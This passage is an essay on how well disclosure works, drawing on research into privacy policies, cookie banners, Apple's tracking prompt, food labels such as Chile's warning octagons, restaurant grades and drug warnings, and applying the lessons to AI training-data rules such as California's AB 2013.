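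In the late 1990s the FTC worried that new laws would stifle the young internet, so it encouraged companies to publish privacy policies voluntarily. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) cites a 1998 report in which 92% of US commercial websites collected data but only 14% told visitors about their practices. More sites published a policy every year after that, and the FTC could sue companies that broke their policies. California later required a policy from sites that collect personal information from its residents. In Europe, consent is one of several grounds for using personal data, but websites generally need it for non-essential cookies, which are small files stored on a visitor's device, often to track them.

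Privacy policies are useful to regulators, who can compare a company's conduct with its written promises even if no customer has read them. But a link to a policy may mislead customers. In a 2005 survey that Solove cites, 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy couldn't share their information with other companies.

### 244 hours a year

McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take an American to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website they visited. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated from audience data that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those policies would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

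Even skimming privacy policies would take an estimated 154 hours a year. This estimate is based on an online test with 212 participants, in which finding one simple fact in a policy took about six minutes.

The number of sites is the least certain part of the estimate, because the audience data covered weeks and months rather than a whole year. McDonald and Cranor give a range of 181 to 304 hours a year. Their much-quoted estimate of the national cost, $781 billion a year, depends heavily on valuing an hour of reading at $35.86 at work and $4.48 at home. If every hour were valued at the home rate, the cost would be about $240 billion. But even 181 hours a year is about three and a half hours a week, and hardly anyone would spend that long on privacy policies. According to *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017), even Cranor, who studies these policies professionally,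 doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them.

### Signing away a first-born child

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested how people behave when signing up by inviting 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to a blog post by Sovern. They could open the privacy policy or skip it with a "quick join" option, and everyone then saw the terms of service.

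Most participants (74%) skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about half an hour to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read. Under these terms, NameDrop would share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and users would hand over their first-born child as payment. Nearly all participants (98%) missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms.

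Older adults behaved much the same way as students, who might not bother to check a site they have come across through a university study. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the test with 500 people aged 50 and over, and 77.6% skipped the policy. In Obar's (2016) submission to Canada's privacy regulator, one participant in the first study calls the policies a hassle when the site is there "to do something much more interesting".

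The few students who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer reading them than those who agreed. Reading may have changed their minds, or wary people may read more.

NameDrop's terms had the right content and arrived before the decision, and users were free to refuse. They failed because almost nobody read them.

### What a careful reader still can't know

Solove argues that notice and consent would fail even if everyone read and understood every policy. One reason is that too many companies hold people's data. He compares users to a student whose five or six teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening. Shorter policies would reduce the reading, but people also can't manage their data at companies they have never heard of.

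The other reason is that companies can combine data. Suppose someone lets a supermarket record their purchases, a fitness app record their sleep and a map app record their journeys. All three privacy policies are accurate, and none of the facts seems sensitive. Years later, a data broker combines the records and works out that the person has a serious illness. The person couldn't have learned about this risk in any detail from the policies, because none of the three companies knew what the broker would do.

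This argument is strongest for data that companies keep for years or pass on to others. Someone deciding whether a torch app may see their location needs to know much less. It also doesn't follow that the law should make these decisions for everyone. Solove worries about the law doing so, because many uses of data have benefits and people reasonably disagree about whether those benefits outweigh the harms.

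In *Murky Consent* (2023), Solove accepts that most privacy consent is a fiction. In the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation* (2024), he proposes that consent should give companies less power and that companies should owe people certain duties regardless of what they clicked. For example, a company might have to avoid harmful uses of data even if its policy mentioned them.

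### Choosing a better moment

People are in a hurry when they sign up for a service, so a short notice at another moment might work better. In *Timing is everything?*, Egelman, Tsai and colleagues (2009) tested this in a laboratory study of online shopping, using icons that rated each shop's privacy. Shoppers would pay more for better privacy if they saw the icons in the search results rather than after choosing a shop. The timing mattered less for people who were willing to look at several shops.

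In *Noticing Notice* (2007), Good, Grossklags and colleagues asked 222 people to decide whether to install programs, some of which behaved like spyware. A short summary shown before installation significantly reduced installations, and a summary shown afterwards led a significant number of people to uninstall. But many people who saw a short notice installed the program anyway and later regretted it.

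In 2015, Rebecca Balebako and colleagues tested whether the timing of a history quiz app's privacy notice affected how well people remembered it. Some people saw the notice in the app store, and others saw it when they opened the app, while they were playing or after they had finished. When asked later what the notice had said, people who had seen it during the game remembered it significantly better than those who had seen it in the app store.

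These experiments support different timings because they measured different things. The shoppers could still go elsewhere when they saw the icons, whereas the quiz players had already installed the app. People may remember a notice well even if it came too late for them to use it. Participants also saw only a few notices, while people browsing the web may see dozens in a week.

### Cookie banners

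A cookie banner usually appears when someone arrives at a website, before they have done anything else there. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues published experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more willing to accept tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each type of cookie separately. With every type switched off by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would have actively agreed to tracking by other companies. Many visitors ignored the banner, so this figure doesn't show that the rest objected.

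Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, followed 563 Americans who had installed a browser extension that displayed the researchers' own cookie consent banners. The extension passed people's choices on to the website where it could, so the choices had real effects. The table gives approximate results for a week of ordinary browsing. A few people accepted only some types of cookie.

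| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options visible | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden behind a settings button | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept" hidden behind a settings button | 18% | 23% | 52% |

Most people accepted when all the options were visible, so trickery doesn't explain every acceptance. But requiring an extra click to reject cut rejections by about two thirds, and hiding the accept button cut acceptances by even more. Many people evidently didn't care enough about either answer to look for it. Changing the colours or order of the buttons made little difference.

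About 52% of participants thought closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance.

A company that designs a consent banner usually profits from one of the answers. Waldman (2018) warns that a design that looks user-friendly can manipulate people into bad choices, and wants regulators to examine how companies present their policies as well as what they write. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Active Online Choices* (2020), a British review of digital services, found badly timed prompts and many default settings that favoured the business. Even a company that has to display a notice at the right moment can design it so that most people give the answer the company wants.

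#### Clicking without reading

Habituation is the tendency to stop paying attention to something one sees repeatedly. In an experiment published in 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent request. People were more likely to accept the request the more it resembled a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of unavoidable agreements had probably trained people to click without thinking.

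The cookie experiment seems to be evidence against this. Farronato and colleagues showed half their participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, and found no significant difference in their choices. But even one banner an hour is a lot, and most participants had presumably been clicking through online agreements for years. The experiment doesn't show how they would treat a request they saw twice a year.

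### Notices that people don't have to read

In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, Calo (2012) argues that sceptics of notice have mostly studied text. He and a colleague once tried to compare short and long privacy policies, but had to give up because no participant clicked on either. He proposes "visceral" notice, which people take in through their experience of a product. For example, lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed requiring phone cameras to make a shutter sound, so that people nearby would know someone was taking a picture.

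A website's style can affect people in a similar way. In one experiment that Calo describes, people answered personal questions more honestly on a brightly coloured page headed "How BAD R U???" than on one with an official-looking seal. A law could therefore require a formal design wherever a site collects sensitive information, but a company that wants more data can apply the same finding by making its pages more casual.

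Calo also suggests showing people what a company has done with their own data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a general privacy policy for users who tested its new features. It also showed these users what it had collected on their computers and asked for their approval before the computers sent the data to the company. Users could check this situated disclosure in a way that they couldn't check the policy, and they could still keep the data from Mozilla by refusing.

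Calo argues that experiences may not lose their effect with repetition as messages do. Pedestrians would learn to ignore signs about silent electric cars, but they would presumably keep avoiding cars that make a noise. He also cites a study in which people paid for coffee more often when a picture of eyes was near the honesty box, and the effect was as strong in week nine as in week two. Later reviews of similar experiments have had mixed results, and nine weeks is short compared with years of browsing. A car is also dangerous every time, whereas tracking rarely has an immediate effect that people notice, so if every website made a noise when it tracked someone, people would probably learn to ignore it.

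Solove also objects that privacy harms are too abstract for visceral notice. A picture of a diseased lung shows what smoking can do, but no obvious picture or sound conveys what a data broker might infer in five years. Visceral notice therefore seems best suited to simple facts about the present, such as that a camera is on.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt is a short question with two buttons, one to allow tracking and one to ask the app not to track. If the user refuses, the phone withholds an identifier that advertisers use to recognise the phone. Apple also forbids apps from shutting out people who refuse.

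About 44% of users agreed to tracking as of 2024, according to industry figures that Farronato and colleagues cite, compared with 61% who accepted cookies on their neutral banner. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Apple's wording discourages sharing and people may consider phone data more sensitive. Meta told investors that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, which is probably more than all but a few privacy policies have cost a company by deterring the people who read them.

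Refusing doesn't stop all tracking. In 2022 Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps before and after the change. Apple had blocked the identifier as promised, but the apps contained about as much tracking software as before, and a few recognised users in other ways.

Apple's prompt and cookie banners both appear close to the moment of use, so timing can't explain why the prompt seems to work better. An app normally shows the prompt once, while cookie banners reappear as people move between sites. The prompt asks about one practice, whereas a banner may cover several purposes and dozens of companies. Refusing the prompt takes one tap, and the phone enforces part of the choice. The evidence suggests that good timing helps when a prompt is rare, concerns a single choice and offers a real alternative. This is an inference from comparing different products, since no experiment has varied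 all these features together.

People who refuse tracking out of habit may understand it no better than people who accept cookies out of habit. Apple's design still protects those who refuse, but it also gives Apple a lot of power over other companies. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had implemented its tracking prompt, including the extra burden on other companies' apps, but didn't object to asking for permission as such.

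### Europe's attempt to reduce cookie banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Visitors would be able to refuse cookies with one click, and a website couldn't ask them again for the same purpose for six months. Sites wouldn't need consent for some low-risk uses, such as counting their own visitors. Eventually people could set their choice once in their browser, which would pass it on to each website. News organisations could ignore that signal, because the Commission worried about their advertising income.

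In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities backed the aim of reducing consent fatigue but criticised other parts of the package. The changes can't take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, so websites still have to follow the existing rules. Under the Commission's timetable, websites would then have two years to start respecting browser signals, and browser makers would have four years to provide them.

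Since April 2025, Germany has allowed approved services to store a person's cookie choices and pass them on to websites. Websites don't have to use these services, and those that earn more when visitors accept cookies have little reason to.

Britain has gone further in removing the need for consent. Since February 2026, websites there have been able to measure their audience without asking permission, as long as they give visitors clear information and an easy way to object. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, also defends separating notice from consent, arguing that privacy disclosures can be valuable even if consent frameworks aren't.

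The American experiment supports the browser setting. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent about seven seconds on each banner. Someone who visits 53 sites a week would spend six and a half minutes on banners if every site had one, which the researchers value at about $4. They estimate that a single browser setting would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than even the best-designed banner, mainly because it would save time. Even people who wanted different settings on different sites would be better off. Users would make the choice once, perhaps while setting up a new laptop, rather than when a website asks for their data.

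## Food labels

Food regulators have mostly moved information closer to the moment of choice. A shopper can read a label just before deciding whether to buy. But the label describes the food rather than the shopper, so food labels fall between aggregate and situated disclosure.

Packets of the same food are nearly identical, so a general description fits each one closely. If the label on a jar of jam lists 50 g of sugar per 100 g, the jar in the shopper's hand contains about that much. An AI model's answers vary, so a published failure rate is much less useful for judging any one of them. Shoppers can also supply the personal facts themselves. Someone who knows they have a peanut allergy only needs to find out whether the biscuits contain peanuts.

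### Tables, menus and warnings

| Label | Where people see it | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition table | Back or side of the packet | Amounts of calories, fat, sugar, salt and other nutrients |
| Menu calories | Next to each dish on the menu | One number per dish |
| Front-of-pack warning | Front of the packet | A symbol on foods that exceed a legal limit |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a standard nutrition table in 1973, and the table has been required on most packaged food since 1994. American restaurant chains with 20 or more locations have had to list calories on their menus since 2018. People reading either one have to judge for themselves whether a number is high, whereas a warning means the government has already decided that it is.

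Calorie counts have the most reliable evidence, and their effect is small. In *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. From 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, they estimated that someone who would otherwise choose a 600 kcal meal chooses 11 kcal less when they see calorie labels, with a plausible range of 6 to 15 kcal. That is a cut of 1.8%, less than the energy in a teaspoon of sugar. They have high confidence in this result. People may also eat 35 kcal less, but that estimate comes mostly from short laboratory studies and is much less certain.

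Someone who ate one labelled meal a day would choose about 4,000 kcal less over a year, which is roughly two days' food. Clarke and colleagues think reductions of this size could matter across a population. But most of the studies involved fairly well-off people, and the review didn't assess whether restaurants changed their dishes.

An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019), combined 60 studies of menus, packets and shelf signs and found larger effects. Labels reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%, and raised their vegetable intake by 13.5%. They had no significant effect on intake of saturated fat, fruit or whole grains, according to Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018). Many of the studies weren't randomised, and some relied on people's own reports of what they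 ate, so the Cochrane estimate for calories is probably more accurate.

Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label, but they searched for studies in 2014, before Chile had introduced its warnings. A later review, *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, found that traffic-light colours multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, while warnings about specific nutrients multiplied them by 3.6. If 20% of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, about 27% would choose it with traffic lights and 47% with warnings. People who know they are in an experiment may look at labels more carefully than when shopping normally, so evidence from a whole country is more informative.

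### Chile's black octagons

Since 2016, Chile has required packaged foods to carry a black octagon for each limit they exceed on sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. The government tightened the limits twice. At first, solid food could contain 22.5 g of sugar per 100 g without a warning, but by 2019 it could contain only 10 g. The same law restricts advertising foods with octagons to children and bans them from schools, so it's hard to tell how much of any change is due to the labels.

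*Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2024) followed the shopping of 2,844 urban households from 2013 to 2019. By the law's second phase, households were buying 36.8% less sugar from "high in" products than the earlier trend predicted, but they also bought more of other foods, which offset some of the fall. Because the law applied to the whole country at once, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Some of their results also changed when they used a shorter period to estimate the trend.

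The law may have improved children's health too. *The impact of Chile's multipronged food labelling and advertising law* (Paraje, Valdés and colleagues, 2026) compared children who started school before and after the first phase. The data covered 321,597 children aged four to six, according to Safe Food Advocacy Europe's *The Lancet study confirms effectiveness of Chilean model in fighting child obesity*. After 18 months under the law, the probability of excess weight was 2.85% lower for girls and 2.40% lower for boys. Hardly any four-year-olds read nutrition labels, but their parents may have shopped differently, and the children would also have seen fewer adverts and found different snacks at school.

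Some of the fall in sugar purchases didn't require anyone to shop differently. If a company cuts the sugar in a drink until it no longer needs a warning, a family that buys the same drink every week will appear in the data as buying less sugar from products labeled "high in" sugar.

### Changing the recipe

Suppose a company sells 10 million packets of biscuits a year at a profit of 20 cents each. A new label will reveal that they contain an unhealthy fat. If the company does nothing, it will lose 3% of its sales to competitors, or $60,000 a year in profit. A healthier oil would add half a cent to the cost of each packet, or $50,000 a year, so changing the recipe is cheaper. Customers who would have kept buying the old biscuits then get healthier ones too, even if they never read labels.

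Trans fat is the best-known example. It raises the risk of heart disease, but manufacturers used partially hydrogenated oils, which contain it, because the oils were cheap and kept food fresh longer. The United States has required nutrition labels to list trans fat since 2006, and many companies changed their oils before the requirement took effect. Shangguan and colleagues estimated that labelling reduced the artificial trans fat in products by 64.3%, but the estimate is based on only three studies and has a plausible range of 37.5% to 91.1%.

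Blood tests also support this. In 2012 researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that blood levels of trans fat in white American adults had fallen by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Many of those people had presumably never checked a label for it. But the drop wasn't all due to the label, because New York City had also restricted trans fat in restaurants, and lawsuits and bad publicity had given companies other reasons to use less of it.

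Labelling led companies to cut sodium in their products by 8.9%, but had no significant effect on calories, saturated fat or sugar in the few studies that measured them. Dariush Mozaffarian, the review's senior researcher, suggested in Tufts University's summary that companies can change additives more easily than natural ingredients. Most customers wouldn't notice if a baker replaced an oil, but they would notice if a butter biscuit had half the butter.

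The trans fat label also had a loophole. A company could print "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram, so someone who ate five servings with 0.4 g each would consume 2 g of trans fat from a packet labeled "0 g". The FDA eventually banned partially hydrogenated oils. In *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*, Mayne (2026) recalls the ban from working at the agency. The label had probably made the ban easier, because many companies had already found alternatives by then, but a ban was still needed to deal with the companies that hadn't.

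#### How Chilean producers responded

Before Chile's food labeling law took effect, companies changed fewer than 2% of products in large Santiago supermarkets specifically to avoid a warning, according to research cited by Sehgal, Ng and colleagues (2026) in *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*. Companies changed more recipes soon afterwards. Reyes, Taillie and colleagues (2020) found in *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* that the share of products over at least one of the law's first-phase limits had fallen from 51% to 44% by early 2017.

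The changes continued as the limits tightened. Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, applied the strictest limits to best-selling products from every year. Under those limits, 70.8% of the products would have needed a warning before the law, compared with 52.5% in 2020. The share of breakfast cereals high in sugar fell by about 40 percentage points, while the share of sweets barely changed. A small recipe change can remove the sugar warning from a cereal slightly over the limit, but boiled sweets are harder to reformulate because they are mostly sugar.

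Sehgal and colleagues tried to separate what producers did from what shoppers did. They matched household purchases of about 3,500 drinks to each drink's sugar content at the time. The sugar people bought in drinks fell 35%, from 17.1 g per person per day before the law to 11.2 g in the second phase.

In the first phase, producers and shoppers contributed roughly equally. New recipes accounted for 1.1 g of the 3.9 g fall, and people buying smaller amounts accounted for 1.2 g. In the second phase, shoppers did most of the work. Switching to other drinks accounted for 1.1 g of a further 2.0 g fall, and new recipes for only 0.3 g. (The method calculates each part separately, so the parts don't add up exactly.)

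This is encouraging for anyone who worries that people will learn to ignore warnings, as they seem to have done with consent requests. But Chile also banned daytime television adverts for "high in" products when the second phase began, which may explain part of the change.

Along with the American rule on mine safety, these new recipes are the best evidence that disclosure can protect people who never read it. But because everyone gets the same recipe, the changes protect people from dangers that most customers share, and someone with an unusual problem may do worse. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the American rules on sesame, which has had to be listed as an allergen on labels since 2023. A bakery that also makes sesame buns would need to clean its equipment very carefully to keep sesame out of its other bread. Some companies found it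 easier to add sesame to the bread and list it. Their labels were accurate, but people with a sesame allergy had less bread to choose from.

### The American front-of-pack rule

The United States still doesn't require front-of-pack nutrition labels. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a box on the front of most packaged food that would rate the food's saturated fat, sodium and added sugar as low, medium or high. As of December 3, 2026, the agency hadn't finalised the rule. Mayne thinks the rule should be a top priority and knows of no reason the FDA couldn't have finished it already.

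The government has recently paid more attention to how companies process food. In June, Crawford (2026) reported in *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition* that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., expected a federal definition of ultra-processed food to reshape front-of-pack labels. The administration released a draft definition on December 2 and gave the public 30 days to comment. Zimmerman (2026) reported in *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* that the definition is for research, but that Kennedy said it could inform future labels.

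A compulsory "ultra-processed" label would face legal trouble. Mayne points out that it would force companies to criticise their own products, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech makes that difficult to require unless the science is strong. The draft definition might count a yoghurt as ultra-processed because it contains pectin, a fibre found naturally in citrus fruit. The administration wrote that the definition doesn't determine whether these foods are harmful.

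The choice of label also affects companies' recipes. Chilean producers often replaced sugar with sweeteners to avoid a warning. Under the American draft, any product with a non-nutritive sweetener would count as ultra-processed. A drinks company that changed its recipe to avoid one label might therefore receive the other, and it isn't obvious which drink would be better for the customer.

### Restaurant grades

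Los Angeles County's hygiene grades could also protect people who never read them, because a cleaner kitchen is safer for every diner. Inspection scores rose after restaurants began posting the grades. Jin and Leslie reported a fall in hospital admissions, but it may have had a cause other than the grades.

In their reanalysis, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so admissions there would have fallen anyway once the outbreak ended. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

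Grades can also fail because they don't measure much. Daniel Ho's 2012 study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and the grading system diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to disputes over grades. A kitchen's cleanliness can change within days of an inspection, unlike the sugar content of a jar of jam. A developer's safety tests have some of the same weakness, because people may later use the model in ways that the tests didn't cover.

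### Nutrition labels for AI

Some researchers call model cards and similar documents "nutrition labels" for AI. Shen, Ho and their colleagues at Stanford think this comparison should worry people who want more transparency. They examine rules on training data, especially California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they used. They identify three gaps between such rules and their goals.

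The specification gap arises when a law doesn't require disclosure of the facts needed to serve its purpose. AB 2013 is partly meant to help with copyright, so a novelist might want to know whether a developer trained a model on their book, but the developer only has to disclose whether its datasets include any copyrighted material. The novelist would need to search the training data for the book, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to allow this.

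As the bill went through the legislature, companies objected that it would expose trade secrets, and lawmakers changed "a description" of the datasets to the vaguer "a high-level summary". Google then published one short statement covering services from advertising to YouTube to its Gemini models. It acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. OpenAI's statement was similarly general. Anthropic gave more detail, but not enough for someone to check whether their own work or data was included.

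xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and destroys trade secrets. The company also complained that the law doesn't explain how consumers would benefit from the information. Shen and colleagues want better disclosure rather than less of it, but they make much the same criticism.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. American food labels are a poor model for enforcement. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Vitamins vary more and break down faster than fat or sugar, so other parts of the label were probably more accurate. Despite the vitamin errors, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, stopped checking them by random sampling. The FDA was policing hundreds of thousands of claims, but from 1998 to 2008 it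 obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, though it also has other enforcement tools.

Competitors sometimes challenge labels in court. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that was only 0.3% pomegranate juice. Shen and colleagues count the suit as a success because the Supreme Court let it go ahead in 2014, though a jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

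Training data is much harder to check than the sugar in a drink, which a laboratory can measure without the manufacturer's help. Nobody can reliably reconstruct a training dataset by questioning the model, because a model may have been trained on a book without being able to repeat it, and can sometimes produce word for word a passage that wasn't in its training data.

AB 2013 also assigns no agency to enforce it. The state would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost more than that per book, so a developer that had downloaded pirated books could save a lot of money by keeping its summary vague. Private lawsuits don't help much either, since a novelist would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose its use of the book, not just because it used the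 book.

The last problem is the impact gap, in which accurate disclosure improves nothing. Ordinary users can't digest a list of thousands of data sources, so Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret such lists. Even a well-informed user may have no alternative. Shoppers who wanted to avoid trans fat could buy other biscuits, but if every good writing model has learned from copyrighted text, a user who objects to that can only stop using them.

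Food labels led companies to remove trans fat and cut sugar, even though regulators rarely took anyone to court. Companies had a specific number to reduce, their competitors had to report the same measure, and they could reduce it without ruining the product. AB 2013 doesn't set a standard format for training-data disclosures. The EU has published a template for its training-data summaries, but the template describes datasets and doesn't give developers a number to reduce, as sugar labels do.

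## Drug labels and AI tools in medicine

Patients need a prescription for most powerful drugs, so US law relies on doctors to read the detailed information about a drug and tell each patient what matters to them. In most states, a drug company that has properly warned the doctor doesn't also have to warn the patient. In 2024 the US government introduced a similar requirement for the AI tools in hospital record systems, but in October 2026 it decided to drop it.

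### Four layers of drug information

| Document | Main readers | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing information | Doctors and pharmacists | The drug company, with FDA approval |
| Boxed warning | Doctors and pharmacists | The drug company, as part of the prescribing information |
| Medication guide | Patients | The drug company, with FDA approval |
| Pharmacy leaflet | Patients | Private publishers, without FDA approval |

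The prescribing information can run to dozens of pages on doses, trial results, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The most serious risks, such as death or permanent injury, go in a black-bordered box at the top. The FDA requires a medication guide only for some drugs, for example when a risk might lead a patient to decide against taking the drug. Pharmacies must include the guide with the drug.

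Each document is the same for every patient. Patients get a medication guide at a useful moment, but they can't learn from it whether their own kidneys are healthy enough for the drug. Their doctor can tell them, having seen the blood test. The situated disclosure is the conversation in which the doctor applies the public facts about the drug to the individual patient.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

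Companies normally have to warn consumers about the dangers of their products. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a prescription drug maker can usually meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor instead. The name comes from Sterling Drug v. Cornish, a 1966 federal appeals court decision about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight.

The doctrine makes sense because of how prescribing works. Doctors are trained to understand technical warnings, and they know the patient's history, which the company doesn't. Patients can't get the drug without a doctor, so the warning always reaches somebody who can withhold the drug. Doctors also have their own legal duty to tell patients about important risks, and patients can sue a doctor who doesn't.

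Courts have made exceptions when some of this is missing. In 1970 a nurse at a Texas clinic gave an oral polio vaccine to Anita Reyes, an eight-month-old girl, who developed polio about two weeks later. No doctor had considered whether she should have it. A federal appeals court ruled in 1974 that the vaccine's maker was responsible for getting a warning to her parents.

Massachusetts made an exception for the contraceptive pill in MacDonald v. Ortho (1985). Healthy women often chose the pill themselves and might see the doctor only once a year, so the state's highest court required makers to warn them directly. Carole MacDonald, who had a stroke, had received a booklet that mentioned potentially fatal blood clots but not strokes. The court upheld a jury's verdict that the warning was inadequate.

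Courts disagree about whether a company that advertises a drug directly to patients must also warn them directly. New Jersey's highest court made an exception for such drugs in 1999, but the Texas Supreme Court refused to in 2012. West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole doctrine in 2007, and the state's legislature restored it in 2016. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law has a more general test, which requires a company to warn patients directly if it has reason to know that doctors won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

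The doctrine determines whom a patient can sue, but it doesn't guarantee that the patient hears about the risk. In a study published in 2006, Derjung Tarn and colleagues analysed recordings of 185 visits in which doctors prescribed new drugs. The doctors explained the purpose of 87% of the drugs but discussed side effects for only 35%.

A patient may also lose a lawsuit over a drug company's inadequate warning if the doctor testifies to never having read it, because a better warning would have changed nothing. Generics account for about nine in ten American prescriptions, but since a 2011 Supreme Court decision, patients have mostly been unable to sue generic manufacturers over poor warnings, because federal law makes those companies copy the brand's label.

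### Whether doctors act on warnings

The doctrine assumes that doctors take warnings into account, but the evidence is mixed. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people with certain illnesses or taking certain other medicines. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning, and the drug's manufacturer wrote to doctors across the country. Walter Smalley and colleagues then compared prescribing at three sites in the years before and after.

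| Site | Users who should not have had cisapride, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 24% |
| Second | 30% | 28% |
| Third | 60% | 58% |

The cisapride warning gave the right information to the right people, but doctors had to remember a long list of dangerous combinations while writing a prescription. The company withdrew the drug from the general US market in 2000.

Software can now check the list for the doctor and raise an alert about the particular patient. That ought to work better, but doctors see so many alerts that they dismiss most of them. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some overrides were sensible, because many alerts concern risks that are small or already known to the doctor. But a doctor who has dismissed twenty unimportant alerts in a morning may well dismiss an important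 one, much as people click through cookie banners.

#### The antidepressant warning

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and teenagers. It based the warning on 24 trials with about 4,400 young patients. Over a few months of treatment, about 4% of those on antidepressants had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide.

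This warning had a much bigger effect on prescribing. In a 2014 study of 11 health plans, Christine Lu and colleagues estimated that antidepressant use fell by 31% among adolescents in the second year after the warnings, relative to the earlier trend. It also fell by 14.5% among adults over 29, whom the warning didn't cover. News coverage probably explains much of the difference from cisapride, since parents and doctors almost certainly saw it.

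Researchers still dispute whether the warning prevented or caused deaths. Lu and colleagues' 2014 study found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which it used as a sign of suicide attempts, rose by 22% among adolescents, or about two extra cases per 100,000. Suicides didn't change significantly. Catherine Barber and other critics replied that these poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that national data on self-harm showed no similar rise. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai, who had worked on the 2014 study, and colleagues reviewed the strongest research and concluded that the warning had led to less treatment of depression and more suicides among young people.

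I think the fall in prescribing is well established and the rise in suicides is plausible but unproven. The warning applied to the whole country at once, so there is no proper control group, and other things affected young people in the same years. The FDA wanted doctors to keep prescribing where appropriate and watch patients more closely, but there is little sign that the warning achieved this. Elaine Morrato and colleagues found in 2008 that doctors hadn't started seeing their young patients more often.

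The boxed warning described a danger of taking the drug, but a doctor seeing a depressed 15-year-old also has to consider the danger of not treating the depression. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults and added that depression itself increases the risk of suicide.

### What patients can understand

Doctors don't always pass warnings on, so patients could benefit from a document of their own, but most medication guides aren't very good. Michael Wolf and colleagues (2012) examined 185 of them and found that they averaged 1,923 words. Most required the reading level of a 15- to 17-year-old, which many American adults don't have. The researchers also gave guides to 449 patients at two Chicago clinics and tested them on the contents. The patients could look up the answers in the guides but got only 53% right on average.

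Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, doctors then at Dartmouth, designed a simpler alternative called the drug facts box. This one-page table compares trial results for people who took the drug with those for people who took a placebo or a different drug. In 2009 they published two randomised trials in which participants saw drug adverts with either the box or the usual small print.

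| Result | With the box | With the small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew which of two heartburn drugs worked much better | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the two had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Would choose the better drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew how much a statin reduced their risk | 72% | 9% |

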